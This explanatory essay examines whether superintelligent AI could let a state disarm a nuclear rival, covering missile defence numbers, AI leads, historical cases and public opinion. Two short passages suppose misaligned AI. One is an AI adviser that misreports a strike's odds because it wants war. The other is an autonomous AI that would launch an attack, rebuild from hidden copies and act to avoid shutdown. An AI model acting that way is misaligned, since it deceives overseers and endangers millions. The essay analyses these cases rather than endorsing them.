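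AI could also save time. Against one Hwasong-18, a 30-second delay adds 2,000 interceptors to the constellation needed, so a system that recognized an attack immediately would be very valuable. In peacetime, few governments would want it to fire without human approval, because a mistake could send interceptors over China or Russia. A government that had just launched a first strike would be more willing, because it would expect retaliation and could authorize the system in advance.

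Better engineering would also help. An interceptor that flew twice as far in the same time would cover four times the area, so the defence would need only about a quarter as many. The other side could respond with missiles that burn for less time. The Hwasong-18 burns for about 40 per cent less time than the older Hwasong-15, which alone makes the constellation needed four times as large.

Cheaper rockets would make little difference, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of the CBO's cost estimate for the orbiting layer. Most of the savings would have to come from the satellites. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, but the ratio is 860 to one, and even a tenfold cut in the defence's costs would leave it at 86 to one.

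### Weapons that avoid missile defence

A retaliating state can also use weapons that never cross the path of these interceptors. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead, and Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. At 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take about three days to travel 7,000 kilometres, much longer than a missile, but the delay hardly matters for retaliation if the drone leaves port before a first strike destroys it. However, it could reach only coastal targets, and a fast underwater vehicle makes a lot of noise, so the attacker might hear it and have time to stop it.

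Cruise missiles and bombers fly too low for interceptors that work in space, so the attacker would need a separate air defence covering every approach to its territory. A ship near the coast could also fire a short-range missile, which would give the defence much less time to respond than a missile from another continent.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers nuclear weapons that agents smuggle into the attacker's country, perhaps years before a war. No missile defence could stop these, but they would be dangerous for their owner. A small team abroad would have to keep a bomb hidden and working, and its government would have to trust the team never to use it without orders. If the other side found the bomb, that alone might start a war. The bomb would deter the opponent only if they suspected it was there, and that suspicion would prompt a search. A desperate state might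 still accept these risks if it thought its missiles no longer worked.

### Catching the survivors of a first strike

If only five single-warhead missiles survived a first strike, the three-layer defence in the example above would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping them all. Even if decoys defeated the midcourse layer, the chance would be about 82 per cent.

The side that strikes first also knows when the war will start. Missile defences normally have to be ready at any moment, but the attacker can move its ships and floating radar into position beforehand, although the movements might warn its victim. The surviving launchers would probably also be far apart and fire at different times, which would make their missiles much easier for orbiting interceptors to stop than ten missiles rising together from one place.

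This helps explain why a defence too weak to stop China's whole arsenal can still alarm China. The American Physical Society notes that the United States plans to have many more interceptors on land and at sea than China would likely have missiles left after an American first strike. Few of the ship-based interceptors would be in the right place, and a single test against a missile of intercontinental range, in 2020, succeeded only under very favourable conditions. But Chinese planners cannot be sure that the system will stay that limited.

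A surviving submarine would launch its missiles close together in both time and place. In 1991 a Soviet submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in less than four minutes from one patch of sea. If 16 such missiles burned for as short a time as the Hwasong-18, the American Physical Society's method implies that the attacker would need about 25,600 orbiting interceptors to have one in range of each missile.

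## Would a large and sudden AI lead change the answer?

A state can usually protect its second strike by adapting to each new threat, for example with quieter submarines or better decoys. But a superintelligence might improve its owner's hacking, sensors and interceptors at once, before the other side could respond to any of them. This is the strongest reason to think ASI could end mutual vulnerability.

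*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares a sudden AI lead with missile development in the 1950s. Long-range missiles arrived in stages, slowly enough for each superpower to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike first. The essay predicts that AI-run military research will produce a similar jump, equal to years or even decades of ordinary progress.

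One broad jump in AI is more dangerous than several separate advances. Suppose a country's silos, mobile launchers and submarines are each vulnerable in one year out of five. If these vulnerabilities are independent, all three forces are vulnerable together in one year out of 125. If they share a cause, such as a rival's lead in AI, all three could be vulnerable together in as many as one year out of five.

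### Strategic monopolies and wonder weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could beat its rivals in most contests, perhaps with advanced drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear. The paper suggests that a monopoly could come from sensors that make the ocean transparent, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops all retaliation, among other things. It also describes superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation", so one superintelligence might supply all of these. The paper does not estimate how likely any of them is.

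The RAND Corporation's Jim Mitre warned a Senate subcommittee about decisive "wonder weapons" that would give a large advantage to whoever got them first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to hack back. Such a strike would not by itself stop nuclear retaliation. He also told the senators that the ability to adopt a new technology had historically mattered more than inventing it first.

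Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether he is right. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything.

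### Would AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale makes the most concrete argument that a large AI lead could erode mutual vulnerability. He thinks a disarming strike is physically possible but that the equipment has been too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A state with a large lead in AI could then pay for several huge projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

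The argument depends on how much of the cost of aerospace equipment is the cost of thinking. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers and analysis, plus propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Administration and sales | 21–22% | Finance, law, contracts, compliance |
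| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Welding, assembly, launches, materials and parts, plus some engineers |

The price of bought-in parts also includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units. Military equipment costs even more because it requires extra paperwork and engineers with security clearances. An AI system would need clearance only once, however many copies were working.

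Pimpale then reverses the cost-exchange ratio in his example of a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile. If interceptors cost only $100,000, it would make sense to keep building them. But that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Judging by the companies' accounts, even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, it would also have to eliminate two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of revenues, which includes welding and raw materials. Pimpale could answer that parts would get cheaper too, as with the star tracker, but companies pay most of their design costs only once. A state that built 20,000 interceptors would already be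 dividing those costs among all of them, so automating the design work would save little on each one.

The starting cost ratio for interceptors in orbit is about 860 to one, so the price of a satellite would have to fall from $22 million to about $26,000 for the two sides to break even.

The attacker doesn't always need a favourable ratio, though. It may only have to stop the few missiles that survive its first strike, and a rich country can afford to spend more than its opponent. The United States, with an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, could spend ten dollars for each Russian dollar and still spend a smaller share of its income.

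Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival's AI made its missiles ten times cheaper too, the ratio would return to its original value. He is probably right that AI will make preparing for a disarming strike much cheaper, but his figures don't show that attackers would gain the advantage.

### The speed of advance and the speed of adaptation

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster, in calendar months or years, than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens, a period in which one side has a new capability that the other side's countermeasures can't yet match.

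Such a window could open in a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, perhaps by helping to build its own successors. It could also open with more ordinary progress if the threatened government was slow to respond. Winter-Levy thinks this happened to the Soviet Union between the 1960s and the 1980s, when its navy was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them.

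The table uses invented numbers to show how a window depends on timing. Times are in months from the start of the attacker's project, and the defender is assumed to need a year to respond once it notices.

| Attacker's project | Attacker ready | Defender notices | Defender ready | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites at an ordinary pace | 24 | 6 | 18 | None |
| Radar satellites built three times as fast | 8 | 2 | 14 | 6 months |
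| Software that finds launchers in existing images | 3 | 24 | 36 | 33 months |

In the second row, the window opens only because the attacker has sped up and the defender has not. If the defender also worked three times as fast, it would be ready in month six, two months before the satellites.

The third window is by far the longest because the defender doesn't know that anything has changed. In the interview, Winter-Levy distinguished this kind of hidden change from visible ones. Other states would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, and they would have time to react. But a rival might not find out that American software had suddenly become much better at reading the images and signals the United States already collects.

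It may also be hard to tell when a rival has a superintelligence. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the test had happened. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nobody is likely to have an equivalent of those filters for ASI. Governments may realize only gradually that an ASI exists.

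The advances a state could most easily keep secret, in hacking and in analysing old data, mainly threaten launchers and communications. Countering submarines on patrol would probably require a lot of new equipment at sea and in orbit. A lead large enough for a disarming strike would therefore be hard to keep secret, unless it included a surprising discovery about how to detect submarines.

### What would slow an attacker down?

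The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case against the erosion of mutual vulnerability, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to pass through factories, production lines and military training, each of which involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. The country that gains most may be the one that best reorganizes its defence industry, which depends as much on its politics as on its AI.

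History partly supports him. The Modern War Institute article cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread through whole economies. But a government with one overriding military goal can move much faster, as the United States did when it built an atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War.

Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear war. Bureaucracy would slow the defender too, and the US Navy owed its advantage to Soviet slowness. Still, the delays probably hurt the attacker more, because it has to make satellites, drones, submarines and missiles from several organizations work together almost perfectly. The defender could gain a lot from one simple order, such as sending more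 launchers out of their garrisons.

Many countermeasures are also cheap and need no advanced AI. A country can use netting and decoys, or drive its launchers faster. Fearon adds that it could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. He also cites Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow. However, lakes are much smaller than oceans, and Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so they would offer less protection against satellites.

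Goldstein and Salib mention a more extreme possibility. A weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which might cause a nuclear winter that harms the attacker too. Missile defences would be useless against this, but carrying out the threat would be suicidal.

Fearon complains that no useful discussion of policy is possible if people can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, because somebody can always imagine an AI that defeats a proposed defence. That is fair, but his own argument has a similar weakness. He says that attempts to escape mutual vulnerability would provoke "concerted efforts" to counter them, and his long list of options shows that a defender with a few years to prepare would be hard to disarm. It is much weaker evidence about a defender that has six months or doesn't know it is in danger.

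### A rival with its own AI

An American lead would matter less against China if Chinese AI were close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the gap at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and partly blamed export controls.

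Other sources report hardly any gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of hard science questions, and the best American model scored 96. On an unpublished programming test, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent, and on a hacking test roughly 32 and 71. The hacking gap is more relevant to nuclear command systems. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, significantly behind at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

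These comparisons cover released models, so they could miss a secret project in either country. If they are roughly right, an eight-month lead matters little at today's pace, because satellites and submarines take years to build. In a fast takeoff it could matter much more. If AI made military research ten times as fast, the leader could do almost seven years' worth before its rival's AI reached the same level. But if AI only doubled the speed of construction, the leader would have 16 months' worth of new equipment by then, and few of its new designs would have been built.

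China may also be well placed to build countermeasures even if it comes second. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout manufacturing, research and government and were not aiming for AGI. If Mitre is right that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, such widespread use could partly make up for weaker models.

### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

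*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large American lead would probably not undo China's deterrent, although China has far fewer warheads than Russia. China has its own AI industry, which could help it automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and design new weapons. Even without matching the United States, China could deter a first strike by keeping American leaders unsure whether it would work, and it could use the time gained to make its forces harder to destroy.

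Russia, by contrast, has a large and varied arsenal, but according to the essay, it has "approximately zero ability to compete in AI" unless another country, such as China, supplies chips and models. On this view, Russia's nuclear weapons would give it time that it couldn't use. Its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, and the country might eventually collapse under the strain, as the Soviet Union did.

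The comparison with the Soviet Union is less encouraging for an attacker than it sounds, because Soviet nuclear weapons outlasted the Soviet state and Russia can still destroy American cities. Many of the countermeasures that protect Russian launchers and submarines depend more on tunnels and discipline than on AI. Russia would be in much more danger if it needed advanced AI just to notice what its opponent could do.

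According to the essay, the remaining nuclear states would be much easier to disarm or dominate because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for instance, relies on China for coal and food. But these states differ a great deal. Britain has a missile submarine at sea and, as a US ally, could probably use American AI. North Korea has no operational missile submarine and would be a likely target of that AI. Pakistan has no submarine deterrent either, but the United States has less reason to attack it.

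### Could an AI leader win without touching the arsenals?

A country with a superintelligence might overpower its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think this would work only where the rivals' vital interests were not at stake. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not believably threaten nuclear war over a country that was not vital to it. Nuclear powers have generally fought proxy wars with conventional forces, and AI could make one side much better at them. That side might then start more of these wars, since it would expect to win. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

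The leader might also try to outgrow its rivals economically until they had to obey. North Korea is the best test so far. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it, yet they have had very little success in making it do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon notes that it has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's, and that no great power could safely invade it. Outside pressure also failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

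Nuclear weapons are not the only reason North Korea has stayed independent. It can also hit Seoul with conventional missiles, and it has had Chinese support. Its independence has not brought it much influence, and most Russians would presumably hate to live in a country as poor and isolated as North Korea. A nuclear state whose rivals outgrow it can become weak and irrelevant in most disputes, but there is little evidence that being outgrown makes its leaders surrender.

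Nobody has tried superhuman persuasion, so this record does not cover it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that it would work very well on an unaided leader but much less well on one with AI advisers. The leader would trust these advisers more than a foreign voice, and they would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. But a country with no advanced AI of its own would have to get its advisers from abroad, possibly from a supplier with its own reasons to influence the leader. Fearon doubts that AI could control minds so effectively, but admits he has no defence to offer if it could.

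A patient country with an AI lead might combine persuasion with pressure in small steps. In the essay's hypothetical example, the United States pushes for Taiwan's independence by building up overwhelming conventional forces, while propaganda convinces the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable attacks on Chinese industry and military research could meanwhile widen the American lead.

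Taiwan would be a very dangerous place to exploit an AI lead, because China may care about it enough to risk a nuclear war. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can keep bidding after it has lost the conventional battle. An American lead in AI would make it easier to sink a Chinese invasion fleet, but Beijing could still raise the risk of nuclear war as long as some of its missiles could still reach American cities.

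## Would a leader trust and use a disarming capability?

Even if an AI lead gave a country the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, its leader would have to decide whether to use it. If the leader made a mistake, the country could lose its cities.

### The odds a leader would need

Call the benefit of a successful strike B and the cost of a failed one D, both measured against staying at peace. If the chance of success is p, striking is worth pB − (1 − p)D on average, and peace is worth zero. Striking beats peace only when

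p > D / (B + D)

B is probably small compared with D, because success removes a threat that the country has lived with for decades, while failure may destroy dozens of its cities. The leader needs a 91 per cent chance of success if D is ten times B, and 99 per cent if D is 100 times B. In the earlier example of three submarines and 40 launchers, only an attack that combined a strike, a delay and missile defence reached 99 per cent, and that was under generous assumptions.

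Some leaders would not strike even if success were certain, because a perfect strike might still kill a great many people. If a leader thinks those deaths would be worse than living with the rival's missiles, B is negative and no chance of success is high enough to justify a strike.

The threshold falls quickly when a leader thinks war is coming anyway. Let q be the chance that the rival attacks first if the leader waits, and W the harm that attack would do. Waiting then costs qW on average, so the leader needs only

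p > (D − qW) / (B + D)

The table assumes that D is 100 times B.

| Chance that the rival attacks if the leader waits | Odds needed if that attack does as much harm as a failed strike | Odds needed if it does three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 89% | 69% |
| 25% | 74% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | Any |

A president who would refuse a 95 per cent chance of success in a quiet year might therefore accept much worse odds in a crisis. In the bottom right cell, even a strike that was sure to fail would look better than waiting, which is the reasoning behind damage limitation.

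A leader might also fear some other disaster, such as the rival building a superintelligence first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy doubted that this fear would influence a leader as much as the risk of retaliation. He said governments know what a nuclear war would look like but are very unsure how bad losing an AI race would be.

### Could a leader trust the AI's estimate?

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so estimates of its chance of success would have to rely mostly on models and intelligence. If an AI did the analysis, people might not be able to follow it.

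Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knew "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She expected doubts, because the AI would also have to be certain it had seen through every Chinese countermeasure.

Even a little doubt makes a large difference. Suppose the AI puts the chance of success at 99.9 per cent, but the president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI has misunderstood something important, in which case the strike is a coin toss. The overall chance is then

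0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.974

That is too low for a leader who needs 99 per cent. The president could strike only if the chance of such a misunderstanding were below about 1.8 per cent.

A record of correct predictions would help a leader trust the AI. The AI might predict that a launcher will leave a certain tunnel at dawn, and a satellite could check. A country could also hide its own submarines and ask the AI to find them. If the AI made 299 correct predictions in a row, and the tests were independent and representative, there would be 95 per cent confidence that it was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the attacker in the earlier example, with 43 targets to destroy, would need a failure rate below one in 4,000, and showing that the AI was that reliable would take almost 13,000 correct predictions in a row.

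The more serious difficulty is that passing these tests would not show that a strike would work. An AI could correctly locate 40 launchers every day for a year and not know that there is a forty-first. Its record would also come mostly from peacetime, and crews behave differently in a crisis. A rival that had noticed the surveillance might let it succeed until a crisis began. And if the AI wanted a war, it could be accurate about everything except whether a strike would work. A computer can check an AI's mathematical proof, but it can't check in the same way that the AI has found every launcher.

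A good record could therefore justify a lot of trust in individual sightings, but hardly 99 per cent confidence in a whole strike. But leaders may be less careful. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of intelligence that it had chemical and biological weapons, and found no stockpiles. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, had reportedly called the case a "slam dunk". Being wrong about Iraq did great harm, but it did not put American cities at risk, so a president might examine the evidence for a disarming strike more closely.

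### The American monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind, so D was much smaller than it would be now, yet President Truman did not attack.

Some officials wanted a preventive war, one fought to stop an enemy from becoming more dangerous. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated one. Ofstie also sat on the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 the board recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this recommendation and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him.

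The best-known proposals for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Anderson had helped write an official report which argued that destroying a force built to attack the United States was "defensive action and not aggression". A leader with a disarming capability could easily make the same argument.

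Truman thought preventive war was foolish, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Winter-Levy thinks American leaders also expected the public to reject an unprovoked attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

There were military reasons too. The United States had few bombs in those years, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. According to Gentile, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but warned that the attacks might also unite the population and make it more willing to fight.

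*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret 1950 review of American strategy, considered war as one of four options but recommended a rapid military build-up. American leaders knew their advantage was shrinking. The review cited intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. It also said that striking first would bring very great advantages early in an atomic war.

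This history is only mildly reassuring. Moral objections mattered, but Truman had no weapon that could have ended the Soviet threat in an hour, so he never had to decide whether to use one.

### Would the public object?

Survey experiments suggest that public opinion might not restrain a president much. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building nuclear weapons. About a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when nuclear weapons were twice as likely to succeed. Those who opposed using nuclear weapons seemed mainly worried that other countries would follow the example and use them against the United States or its allies.

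*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a survey experiment modeled on Truman's decision to bomb Japan. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could either send troops to Tehran, which would likely kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city. One group read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, another that it would kill 2 million, and a third that a conventional attack would kill 100,000.

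*How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that at least 59 per cent of the Americans surveyed would have approved of each attack on Iran if the president had ordered it. Fewer preferred each attack to an invasion. Most preferred the attacks that would kill 100,000 people, but not the one that would kill 2 million. In another version of the survey, the United States could also end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 per cent chose that deal, and 40 per cent still chose the nuclear strike.

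Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used the same kind of scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of soldiers at risk. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 14 per cent when the story did not mention American deaths to 50 per cent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill 2 million, the share rose from 15 to 36 per cent. More than 20 per cent preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. Respondents who held punitive views on domestic issues such as the death penalty were the most willing to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and colleagues warn against assuming that leaders would decide more rationally.

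These experiments are weaker evidence about support for a disarming strike than they seem. In the Iranian scenarios, Iran starts the war, and Preble notes that Americans might be less willing to support an attack that their own country had started. The targets also can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so respondents don't have to consider the risk of losing an American city. Similar experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found 37 to 54 per cent support for nuclear use, again against targets without nuclear weapons.

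People may also not take such stories seriously. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize these experiments for relying on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In another survey, by the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab, most Americans opposed a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The lab's director wrote in Iran Daily that only about half of the respondents with military training said they would obey an order to carry one out. Real launch crews would probably be more obedient, since they train for the task.

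A president planning a surprise attack could not consult the public first. But the surveys suggest that a president who believed the attack would save American lives could expect many Americans to approve afterwards.

### Threatening instead of striking

A state might not have to use its superiority if other states gave way because of it. Two statistical studies published in 2013 have conflicting findings on whether this happens.

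Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked at 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals about 54 per cent of the time, and the side with fewer about 15 per cent. Kroenig argues that the superior side can run greater risks because it would suffer less in a nuclear war.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. About 20 per cent of threats from nuclear states succeeded, compared with 32 per cent of those from other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for extracting concessions, because few demands are important enough to justify a nuclear strike.

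The studies partly measure different things. A state that keeps what it already has can count as a winner in Kroenig's data, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Nuclear superiority could help a state keep what it has without helping it force others to change. Kroenig's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a few crises supply many of his pairs of opponents and the United States is often the superior side. The United States may have won some of those crises for other reasons, such as its stronger navy around Cuba in 1962.

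Neither study includes a state that could reliably disarm a nuclear rival. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may offer the closer comparison, since many of the threats were against countries without nuclear weapons, and a disarmed rival would be in roughly the same position. Those countries often refused to give in. Winter-Levy similarly points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both.

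The American nuclear monopoly provides only limited evidence about whether nuclear threats work, because Truman never tested an explicit one. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he had no bomb, and *NSC 68* said that Western military strength had not led Moscow to relax its pressure. But the National Security Council also wrote that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to get an agreement.

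Sechser and Fuhrmann are probably right about ordinary disputes. A rival that believed it was about to lose its whole arsenal might concede much more. But it would have to believe the threat, and the proof needed to convince it could also help it fix the weakness.

### Attackers with less to lose

A leader who did not care much about civilian deaths would accept worse odds. The threshold falls from 99 to 75 per cent if D is three times B, and to 50 per cent if they are equal. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essayist suggests that authoritarian rulers would have fewer qualms than democratic ones about sacrificing people for long-term security.

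Rulers do sometimes sound willing to accept enormous civilian losses. Mao Zedong told other communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. But once he had nuclear weapons, he kept a small arsenal and promised not to use it first. Mao never had a disarming capability, so his caution doesn't show what he would have done with one. Still, even a ruler who is indifferent to civilians usually wants to stay alive and in power, and an opponent can aim its surviving missiles at bunkers, army bases and the ruling party's offices.

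Automation could weaken this restraint. A government that needs workers and soldiers has a practical reason to protect them. The essayist worries that this reason would disappear once machines ran the factories. He expects this to lead more to riskier bargaining, such as threatening war over a larger share of the Moon, than to deliberate attempts to win a nuclear war.

An AI that made its own decisions might have even less to lose. A reader of the essay argued that an AI could accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because it could restore itself from copies and rebuild. If such an AI would lose only a tenth as much from a failed strike as it would gain from a successful one, it would attack whenever its chance of success was above 9 per cent.

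That depends on whether the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild. Copies of a program are easy to hide, but they need electricity, computers and eventually new chips, and a few very complex factories make the most advanced chips. An AI that still depended on human workers would also lose many of them. If its lead was growing, it could wait for better odds, unless it expected people to shut it down or a rival AI to catch up. To deter an AI like this, a nuclear state would have to threaten power stations, data centres and chip factories, including any that the AI had hidden.

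## How would states react if they feared losing their second strike?

A government that feared a disarming strike would have to act on guesses about what its rival could do, because the rival would keep the relevant technology secret, so it might react to a capability that did not exist. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the pace of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about that pace.

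Some experts already think AI has exposed hidden forces. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with drones, phone hacking and sensors in space, provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. The public evidence on submarines is much weaker than his claim suggests, but a Chinese or Russian planner cannot be sure that he is wrong.

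Governments would also run a risk by waiting for proof that a rival could find all their weapons. Silos and submarines take years to build, so any started then would come too late.

### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, expecting this, may shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

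A small suspicion can grow quickly in this way. Suppose two leaders each think there is a 2 per cent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Each has a breaking point, the chance of enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. Neither knows the other's breaking point, but both know that it is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent.

There is then a 4 per cent chance that the other leader's breaking point is below 2 per cent, so the total chance of attack is nearly 6 per cent. A leader with a breaking point of 5 per cent, who would have waited at 2 per cent, now has a reason to strike. Counting such leaders raises the chance to 14 per cent, and repeating the reasoning raises it to 29, then 58, then 100.

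If both sides have a secure second strike, striking first gains very little, and perhaps no leader would do it unless they thought the chance of being attacked was at least 50 per cent. The chance of attack then stays at 2 per cent. If a quarter of leaders have thresholds spread evenly below 50 per cent and the rest have higher ones, it settles at about 4 per cent. Real leaders don't calculate like this, but the example shows why a modest loss of confidence might do little harm and a larger one might be disastrous.

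The RAND Corporation applied this kind of worry to AI in April 2018, when it published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn. In its summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND says that better sensors might expose submarines and mobile missiles. A state might want the ability to strike first only as a bargaining tool, but its rival could not be sure of that, so the ability alone would undermine stability.

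Geist and Lohn thought AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely, and were more concerned that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks. They also thought AI could prevent misunderstandings by better analyzing a rival's movements, and might eventually make fewer mistakes than people do. Their study drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts, so its findings are informed opinion about 2040.

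### How a state might protect its weapons

Building more warheads and decoys is the least dangerous response. A state that wants 50 warheads to survive an attack needs 200 if it expects a quarter of them to survive. If that estimate falls to a tenth, it needs 500. Its rival may respond to the 300 new warheads by building more too, since a warhead that can retaliate can usually also strike first. Decoys don't have this problem, but they make it harder for inspectors to count the real weapons.

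Even James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could end mutual vulnerability, accepts in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that it might cause this sort of arms race. He adds that states might make costly or dangerous changes to how they deploy and control their weapons.

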